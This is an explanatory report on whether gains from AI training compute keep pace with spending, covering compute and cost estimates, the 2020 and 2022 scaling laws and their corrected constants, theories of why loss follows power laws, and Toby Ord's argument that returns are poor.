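# Whether Returns to AI Training Compute Match the Investment

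## Training compute and how fast spending on it has grown

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. For the largest language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and company spending on it has also grown several-fold a year. Few people doubt that the models have become much more capable over the same years. People disagree about whether the gain is in proportion to the cost, partly because they don't all count the same things as the gain or the cost.

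The question matters to forecasters because, if most of the gains come from compute, the pace of future progress depends on how much ability the next tenfold increase adds and how long such increases can continue. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), attributes much of the progress so far to growing compute and adds that sustaining the recent growth takes exponentially more capital.

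### How a language model uses compute

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. The model computes these probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Nearly all of the computation consists of multiplying numbers that represent the text by parameters and adding up the results. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. The amount of computation is counted in FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The Nvidia H100, which the industry uses as a reference point, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second.

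A new model starts with random parameters and produces gibberish. In pretraining, the developer runs it over a large body of text. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An algorithm then calculates which way a small change to each parameter would have raised the probability of the actual next token, and adjusts each parameter slightly in that direction. Recent models repeat this process over trillions of tokens. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not been trained to follow instructions or complete tasks.

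Further training follows, and a growing part of it is reinforcement learning (RL). Instead of text to predict, the model gets tasks, such as solving a math problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass certain tests. It makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token sequences that led to success more likely. Much of the compute in this stage goes into generating the attempts.

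Once the parameters are fixed, every use of the model is inference. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again for the next, so inference compute grows with the length of the output. Since late 2024, developers have deliberately increased it by having models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, though more compute in initial training continues to help.

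### Counting the operations

For pretraining there is a simple rule. If a model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, its pretraining compute C is approximately

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The six has two parts. To produce its prediction for a token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how every parameter should change takes about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. (Inference involves only the prediction, so it costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.)

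Take GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. It has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

A single H100 running at a quarter of its peak speed would need about 40 years to do this much computation. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per training token also reproduces later estimates. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

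Many newer models route each token through only a fraction of their parameters, so N should include only that fraction. Compute for RL training should be calculated separately, because the model can generate much more text than it learns from.

### The growth in training compute

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 4 × 10²¹ | |
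| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 75 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 70 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 |

These figures vary in reliability. OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-2's training, so that number is a rough outside estimate. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the hardware and the length of the training run, and calls the result low-precision; it rates its Grok 3 figure as high-precision. When a developer reveals too little for such estimates, as with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI infers from the model's test scores how much compute it probably used. When it tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A larger problem is that compute figures inferred from test scores cannot serve as evidence of how test scores respond to compute,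 because the reasoning would be circular.

The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Larger runs may have gone unreported, because developers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges, and they have the hardware for far larger runs. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI ended 2025 with chips equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Running at a quarter of peak speed, that many chips could match Grok 4's entire training compute in about two weeks. No developer would use all its chips for one run, but it would be surprising if Grok 4's were still the true record at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected in May 2025 that there would be 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

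Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has grown about 10,000-fold in total. It has grown because developers run more chips in parallel, train for longer, and use better chips.

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for this rate is 4 to 6 times a year. Over six years, a rate of 4 compounds to about 4,000-fold and a rate of 6 to about 47,000-fold. Growth in the table is in the lower part of the range. Compute rose by a factor of about 1,700 from GPT-3 in mid-2020 to Grok 4 in mid-2025, or about 4.3 times a year. This figure may differ from Epoch AI's estimate because Epoch AI fits its trend to the five largest models at each date and GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. Because data after early 2025 are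 thin, the most recent growth rate is less certain than the rate for the whole period.

### What a training run costs

Chips improve, so training costs grow more slowly than compute. Epoch AI finds that costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. If that is right and compute is growing by a factor of 5, a dollar should buy roughly 1.43 times as much compute each year, which is close to the 1.49 that Epoch AI measures directly from chip sales since 2023. In *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, Cottier and Rahman (2024) had earlier estimated slower cost growth for the largest models, equivalent to a factor of about 2.8 a year.

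Developers seldom publish the price of a single run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and Epoch AI took similar comments from the company to mean the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Neither was a very large run by the standards of early 2025. For others, an outsider has to convert FLOP into dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

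cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For pretraining, Denain and Wu assume a utilization between 15% and 35% and a rental price between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would take about 560 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion. The cost falls to $0.6 billion at the highest utilization and lowest price, and rises to $2.8 billion at the lowest utilization and highest price.

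Both ends of the range are uncertain. Denain and Wu chose their utilization figures for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, so a developer with better hardware should have costs nearer the bottom. RL training pushes costs toward the top, because chips generating attempts run well below the speeds they reach in pretraining. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold each year, the largest runs a year after Grok 4 would have cost between $2 billion and $10 billion, though this is an extrapolation and no developer has reported such a figure.

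### The run, the research and the whole bill

All of these sums are for the final training run, which produces the model people use. Most comparisons of compute with ability are based on this run, but it accounts for only a small part of the model's development cost. Before it, a company tests ideas at many smaller scales, generates synthetic training data, and trains models it never releases.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it, or 9.6%, went to the final training runs for its released models, including GPT-4.5. Because one company in one year is weak evidence for a general pattern, they also examined two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of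 the final runs from the published details of the models, assuming that the spending came a quarter before release. By their estimate, final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

So final runs took less than half of the spending in all three, though the exact shares are less certain. About 40% of MiniMax's training total comes from one video model, which might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the company's video models, final runs' share falls to about 12%. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

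The gap between the cost of a final training run and the total cost of research matters most when one company copies another. A developer that already knows what works can skip many of the experiments, and may then reach the same ability for a fraction of what the leader paid. If so, followers should put a larger share of their research compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

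A company's total computing bill is larger still, because it includes inference for customers. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and half to inference, and that the company has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half in 2025, as they did in 2024, they cost about $0.8 billion, a twentieth of the bill. Either the $16 billion or the $0.8 billion may be called the investment, and comparing the progress of OpenAI's models with one is very different from comparing it with the other.

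Anthropic's spending breaks down similarly. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. The combined $6.8 billion is a little over 40% of OpenAI's compute spending, which matches separate reports of the ratio between the two companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

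Even OpenAI's total compute spending is somewhat uncertain. Microsoft and other cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's models on their own machines, and that compute probably does not appear in OpenAI's figures. Epoch AI estimates that including Microsoft's share might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%.

Whether returns are in proportion to investment depends more on how fast each of these quantities grows than on how large it is. If final runs always took a tenth of research spending, the two would grow at the same rate, and an analyst could use either. But the published rates differ. Compute in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, and the cost of those runs grows 3.5-fold. OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute grows threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Some of the spread comes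 from cheaper chips and some from the uncertainty in each estimate. It is hard to tell whether final runs' share of the total is also changing, because the only estimate for a leading company covers 2024.

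## Returns measured as prediction error: the scaling laws

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to lower its average error in predicting the next token, which researchers call the loss. A lower loss is the most direct return on training compute. Since 2020, researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate the loss to compute, model size and amount of data. Under one well-known formula, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Under another, halving the part of the loss that training can remove takes 50 to 90 times as much. Both figures appear in arguments about whether AI is worth its cost, and they differ mainly because the second excludes the loss that training cannot remove.

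### How to calculate loss

To measure a model's loss, researchers give it text that it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse the sign and average the results:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T

Here T is the number of predictions and p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token in its first prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that some charts label the same quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

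Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is Paris", with each word as one token, and assigns these invented probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | capital | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| The capital | of | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| The capital of | France | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| The capital of France | is | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| The capital of France is | Paris | 0.9 | 0.11 |

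The last column adds up to 11.03, so the loss is 2.21 nats per token (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms). Since e^2.21 is about 9, a model that always gave equal probability to nine tokens, including the correct one, would have about the same loss. A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a loss of 10.8.

Nearly all of the loss in this example comes from "capital" and "France", which nobody could reliably predict from so little context. "Paris", the word that requires knowledge to predict, adds only 0.02 to the average. A model that had never learned the capital of France and gave "Paris" a probability of 1% would have a loss of 3.11. Such words are a small minority in a large body of text, so a real gain in knowledge may change the loss only slightly.

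### The law of 2020

A power law is a relation of the form y = a × x^−k. If k is 0.5, for example, quadrupling x halves y, and halving y again takes another quadrupling. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − k × log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope −k when both axes are logarithmic. On ordinary axes, it drops steeply and then flattens out.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found lines like this over a very wide range. The team, most of it at OpenAI, trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and learned from between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For each amount of compute, the team looked for the model size with the lowest loss on text set aside for testing.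 They also corrected for having used the same batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments) in most runs, which is not the most efficient choice at every scale. The best losses then followed a line across about eight orders of magnitude in compute:

L ∝ C^−0.050

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰ times the compute, or about a million times. The philosopher Toby Ord has used this figure to argue that returns to compute are poor. The figure is uncertain because a small change in the exponent changes it a lot. Before the correction for batch size, the exponent was 0.057, which would put the figure at about 190,000.

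Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. With ten times the compute, they recommended training a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to very large models such as GPT-3.

The formula implies that loss would approach zero with enough compute. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this couldn't be right, since text is partly unpredictable. They also found a contradiction in their results. Their recipe increases training data slowly as compute grows, and past a certain point the compute formula predicts a lower loss than that much data could support. They estimated that this point was at a loss of about 1.7 nats and roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected the law to fail at or before that point. GPT-4's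 training compute was more than 20 times their 9 × 10²³ FLOP estimate.

### The law of 2022 and its correction

Two years later, a team at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the final losses with this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

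N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Together they make up the reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

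E applies only to the mixture of text in the team's dataset. Other text can be much easier or harder to predict. Their model Chinchilla, for example, had an error of 0.34 bits per byte on computer code and 1.03 on chat logs.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) gave very different advice on budgets from that of Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. It recommended doubling the data whenever model size doubles, and two other methods gave nearly the same answer. It attributed most of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters and which developers reduce during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they needed to be, and so made extra data look less useful. The 2020 models were also much smaller,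 many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

But the published constants did not fit the team's own data well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the data points from a chart in the 2022 paper by converting the position and color of each dot back into numbers. They left out five outliers and fitted the same formula to the rest:

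L = 1.817 + 482.0/N^0.348 + 2085.4/D^0.366

The difference had two causes. The 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The program that searched for the best constants also stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. This early stop explains why the paper reported margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The old constants implied that a model should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with the team's two other methods.

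The corrected formula also explains Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. It gives Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.13, so Gopher was large enough but was trained on too little data. For Chinchilla, both penalties are about 0.08, and their sum is slightly lower than Gopher's.

### From model size and data to compute

To turn this formula into a law about compute, one has to ask for the lowest loss that a given budget can buy. Since C ≈ 6 × N × D, a larger model leaves room for less data. The best split is at the point where shifting a little compute from one to the other would no longer help. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero with C fixed gives

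α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. For this to happen, N must grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting the first of these into A/N^α shows that the size penalty falls as C^−(αβ/(α+β)), and the data penalty falls at the same rate. The result is

L = E + K × C^−κ, with κ = αβ/(α+β)

where K is a constant. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the same derivation in compact form. The two sets of constants lead to these figures:

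| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.366 |
| κ | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Cut in reducible loss from 10 times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 91 times | 49 times |

If compute for the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year and nothing else changes, the reducible loss should halve every 2.4 to 2.8 years. Returns still diminish, because each halving takes 49 to 91 times as much compute as the one before and removes half as much loss.

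### Why one figure is a million and the other is below a hundred

The million-fold figure is for halving the whole loss, while the other figures are for halving only the part above the floor. In large models, that part is small. By the corrected fit, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the irreducible floor and 0.16 is reducible (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Ten times the compute would cut the reducible part by 34%, to 0.10, but the whole loss by less than 3%, to 1.92.

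Tenfold compute removes 34% of the error if error means the loss above the floor, but only 3% if it means the total loss. The 2020 formula predicts an 11% cut in total loss, to 1.76, which is below the floor. Halving Chinchilla's loss would bring it to 0.99, which no amount of compute could achieve under the 2022 law. The million-fold figure comes from extending the 2020 formula, which has no floor, into a range where the floor matters a great deal.

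The two laws are compatible over part of the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured. When the reducible part is a fraction f of the total loss, the total loss falls with a local exponent of κ × f. With κ at 0.178, this exponent is 0.050 when f is 28%. The corrected fit puts this at about 10²⁰ FLOP, within the range of the 2020 experiments. The match is only rough because the two teams used different text and counted parameters differently, and a curve with a floor should have been steeper at low compute than the 2020 line was.

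The reducible loss, which is the loss's distance above its floor, seems the better measure of returns because spending cannot reduce the rest. Even Kaplan and colleagues suggested that, near the floor, this distance would be more meaningful than the whole loss, and that a small decrease in it might go with a large gain in ability. But calculating it requires an estimate of the floor, whereas the whole loss can be measured directly.

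### What developers use now

The constants in both papers are now out of date. The form of the 2022 law has lasted better, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) calls it arguably the most popular one for fitting scaling laws. A developer typically trains a series of small pilot models with its own data and design, fits a floor, a coefficient and an exponent to their losses, and extends the curve to the planned run. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends leaving some pilot runs out of the fit to check whether the curve predicts their losses.

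New fits are necessary because the best ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on details such as data quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and others in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

Developers also have a reason to depart from the compute-optimal balance on purpose. It gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which grows with the number of parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 39 tokens per parameter, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the corrected fit, a compute-optimal model could have reached the smaller model's loss with less than a quarter of the training compute. But that model would have had about 34 billion parameters, and each token it produced would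 have cost about four times as much. For a model with many users, the extra training can easily pay for itself. (The calculation goes far outside the range of the original data, so the numbers are only indicative.)

Comparing loss with training compute can understate the return. If a developer trains a small model for much longer than the compute-optimal balance requires, the return on its training compute will look poor by the scaling law. The choice is still sensible, because part of the return is cheaper inference.

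### Why loss follows a power law

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their scaling laws, and warned that without one it was hard to say when to trust them. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the question of why such laws hold as unresolved.

Most proposed explanations start from the text. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law known as Zipf's law, in which the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the third about a third as often. Suppose that facts and patterns in language are distributed similarly, with the k-th most common one appearing in proportion to k^−(1+s), and that a model learns the most common ones first. After it has learned n of them, the remaining error is the sum of the frequencies of all the rarer ones, which is roughly proportional to n^−s, a power law in n. If n grows as a power of compute,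 the loss will also follow a power law in compute.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed theory of this type in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, using two measurable properties of text. They find that uncertainty about the next token falls roughly as n^−γ when n preceding tokens are known, and that the statistical link between two tokens weakens roughly as n^−δ when they are n tokens apart. A dataset of D tokens contains random noise of about D^−½, so a model can detect links only up to the distance where n^−δ is as large as the noise, which is D^(1/(2δ)). More data lets the model use text from further back, and the reducible loss falls as D^−(γ/(2δ)).

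For a collection of simple children's stories, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and δ = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small models on both datasets, and the loss fell at about the predicted rates, even though they had not adjusted anything to make the numbers match. But their models could use only a few tens of preceding tokens, while the largest models are trained on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once.

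There is also evidence that loss can follow a power law when the data have no obvious power law in them. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports this result for models trained on artificial sequences, such as random walks on a network of points.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come mainly from how the models work. They identify three mechanisms:

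- As a model's predictions become more confident, the signal for correcting them fades. This makes the loss fall as training time to the power −1/3.
- A model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions to keep them apart, so they interfere with each other. The resulting error falls in inverse proportion to the model's width.
- Many layers in a deep model make similar small corrections, whose errors partly cancel out. This error falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers.

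The first mechanism gives a data penalty that falls as D^−1/3. If developers choose a good ratio of width to depth, the second and third combine into a size penalty that falls as N^−1/3. With α and β both at 1/3, κ is 1/6, and halving the reducible loss takes 2⁶, or 64, times the compute. The corrected Chinchilla exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 are both within two standard errors of 1/3. Liu and Gore also find a good match with two other model families, Pythia and Farseer, but they present their view as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

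Cagnetta and colleagues predict exponents for data that are only about half as large. Liu and Gore suggest that both theories may be right at different stages of training. The statistics of the text may matter most early on, when predictions are still vague, and the mechanisms inside the model may matter most later.

Future returns depend on which theory is right. If the exponent depends on the text, better data might make the loss fall faster with every tenfold increase in compute. If Liu and Gore are right, better data and methods mostly change the coefficients, which reduces the compute needed by a constant factor, but the next halving still takes 64 times as much compute. They point to Muon, a newer algorithm for adjusting parameters, which gives a constant-factor speedup over the older standard but leaves the exponent about the same. However, they think very different designs could have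 better exponents.

### How far a fit can be extended

Scaling laws work well for short extrapolations. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports successful predictions across one order of magnitude. To test longer extrapolations, the study repeated the same fit on separate samples of 128 training runs each, using models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged far from it, because the predicted loss there is mostly the estimated floor, and estimates of the floor varied widely.

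The floor is hard to estimate because a lower floor with a smaller exponent can fit the same points almost as well as a higher floor with a larger exponent. *Ambiguous Fits* notes that when several sets of constants fit equally well, the fitting algorithm determines which set a researcher gets. The history of the Chinchilla constants shows how much the algorithm can matter.

The two Chinchilla fits disagree when extended to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's training run. The original constants, before rounding, give a total loss of 1.77, of which 0.08 is reducible. The corrected constants give 1.86, of which 0.05 is reducible. Although both fits describe the same experiments, the total loss from the first is below the floor of the second. The standard error of the corrected floor is 0.03, more than half of the estimated reducible loss. Nobody can tell from these experiments how close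 today's largest models are to the floor on that kind of text.

The shape of the curve is uncertain as well. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their results, so projections from their smallest models differed from those from their largest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises treating a scaling law as a description of a particular range of experiments, since different ranges can have different slopes. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) notes that exponents can change with how researchers prepare the data, and that the power-law form itself may partly result from fitting too restricted a set of formulas.

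These doubts affect the two halving figures differently. The range of 49 to 91 comes from models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and applying it to models hundreds of times larger assumes that neither the floor nor the exponent has changed. Testing that assumption would require the loss and training compute of recent large models. OpenAI published a chart of its base models' losses in November 2026, but it plots them by date. Raschka wished for a version that plotted them against training compute.

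## What it would mean for returns to match investment

Halving the reducible loss takes 49 to 91 times as much compute. Whether that is a poor return depends on the standard used, and people who argue about it often have different standards in mind.

### Kinds of returns

Write C for an input, such as compute, and Y for an output, such as a test score. Four relations between them come up in arguments about AI:

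- Proportional returns: Y = k × C, so doubling the input doubles the output.
- Diminishing returns: each extra unit of input adds less than the one before. A power law Y = k × C^ε behaves this way when ε is between 0 and 1.
- Logarithmic returns: Y = a + b × log C, so every tenfold increase in input adds the same amount. This is a severe kind of diminishing returns.
- Increasing returns: each extra unit adds more than the one before, as in a power law with ε above 1.

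| Input | Proportional (Y = C) | Diminishing (Y = C^0.5) | Logarithmic (Y = 1 + log₁₀ C) | Increasing (Y = C^1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 2 | 32 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 32 | 4 | 32,000 |

Elasticity is the percentage gain in output from 1% more input. For a power law, it equals the exponent ε, so proportional returns have an elasticity of 1. Few inputs have an elasticity that high on their own. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital, such as machines and buildings, on national output.

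The average return is all the output divided by all the input, while the marginal return is what one more unit of input adds. (Elasticity is the marginal return divided by the average.) In the diminishing column of the table, an input of 100 has produced 0.1 units of output per unit of input, but the next unit will add only about 0.05. A company can therefore have earned a good return on everything it has spent so far and still lose money on its next purchase. The two returns are easy to confuse, for example in weather forecasting. Thompson and colleagues report that forecasts are worth about $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, and that ten times the computing power cuts the error of a three-day temperature forecast by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. The $31.5 billion is the value of all forecasting, so the value of the next third of a degree can't be worked out from it.

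Progress per year is a separate measure, because it depends on how fast the input grows. If returns are logarithmic and compute grows fivefold a year, output rises by the same amount every year. Each tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months. If the cost of the largest runs grows 3.5-fold a year, it rises about sixfold in that time, so each equal gain in output requires a run that costs about six times as much as the last.

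### Ord's argument that returns are poor

The best-known case against scaling as an investment of resources is Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), which the research organization Forethought hosts. It starts with how much compute developers have needed to improve their models. When OpenAI launched its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it showed a chart of the model's score in a hard high-school mathematics contest rising in a straight line with compute. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in score required multiplying compute by the same factor. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each visibly better than the previous model, but each took about 70 times as much compute to train as that model. Ord points out that people would expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources in any other area of life.

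To put a number on the problem, Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Under the 2020 law, loss falls as C^−0.050, so accuracy rises as C^0.050. Turning this around gives the compute required for a given accuracy a:

C = k × a²⁰

Doubling accuracy takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. By the same method, the required training data grows as the 11th power of accuracy and the number of parameters as the 13th.

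Ord then asks what sort of method scales like this. When a program needs exponentially more resources for each equal gain, computer scientists usually suspect brute force, such as trying every possible solution in turn. A power law grows more slowly than an exponential, but computer scientists rarely consider powers above 3 manageable, and 20 is far above that.

Ord thinks better algorithms don't help much. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. This lowers the constant k but leaves the exponent at 20, and computer scientists would not think much of repeated constant-factor improvements to an exponential-time algorithm.

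Ord does not conclude from this that the investment is a mistake. He thinks progress has been impressive per year but is probably getting worse per dollar on most measures. The scaling laws impressed Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two early champions of scaling, because there was so much room to spend more. A large company could afford runs thousands of times bigger than any before, and the result might be a system able to replace more than half of all human labor. Ord adds that a model's earnings may rise much faster than its accuracy. If they rose faster than compute, each extra dollar would earn more than the last, which would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Models might also become good enough to improve their own algorithms before the money runs out.

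### Accuracy and the floor

Ord's accuracy measure divides by the whole loss, including the part that no model could remove. A 2020 thought experiment by Kaplan and colleagues shows why this is a problem. If someone added a string of random tokens to every passage a model reads, the loss would rise by a fixed amount at every scale because no model can predict random tokens, but the models would have learned just as much as before.

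Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.8 is the floor, and 49 times the compute halves the remaining 0.2. The loss falls to 1.9 and Ord's accuracy rises by about 5%. Over this range, the required compute grows as the 76th power of accuracy. If random tokens added 1.0 to every loss, the same improvement would take the loss from 3.0 to 2.9, and the 76th power would become the 115th. An exponent that rises this much when noise is added to the text seems a poor guide to how efficiently a model learns.

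Defining accuracy as one divided by the reducible loss removes this problem. The two Chinchilla fits then give a power between 5.6 and 6.5. That is still about twice Ord's limit for manageable problems, so his claim of steeply diminishing returns still holds, though the power is much smaller.

Ord also argues that the 2022 Chinchilla results imply even worse returns. In Hoffmann and colleagues' plot of lowest loss against compute, the line bends where a power law would be straight, and Ord infers that the required compute grows faster than any power of accuracy. A constant floor would bend the line in the same way because, as *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, the best loss for each budget flattens as it approaches the floor. With the corrected constants, the local exponent drops from about 0.07 at 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to 0.03 at 6 × 10²¹. Ord is right about the total loss, but the bend is not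 evidence that larger models are worse at learning what can be learned.

### Whether poor scaling means a poor method

Returns can diminish steeply because of the problem as well as the method. Suppose a pollster estimates an average from a random sample. Halving the typical error takes four times as many people, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. The returns diminish, but nobody would call the pollster's method brute force.

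*Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026), an essay on why scaling laws exist, argues that something similar holds for deep learning, so a low exponent mostly reflects how rare the remaining features of the data are. This is not settled, since Liu and Gore attribute the exponents largely to how the models work.

Logarithmic returns also turn up in fields that most people would call successes. Thompson and colleagues measured how performance had changed with computing power in five of them:

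| Field | Change with 10 times the computing power | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more rating points | 0.05 |
| Go | 246 more rating points | 0.05 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F less error | 0.04 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 0.04 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 0.11 |

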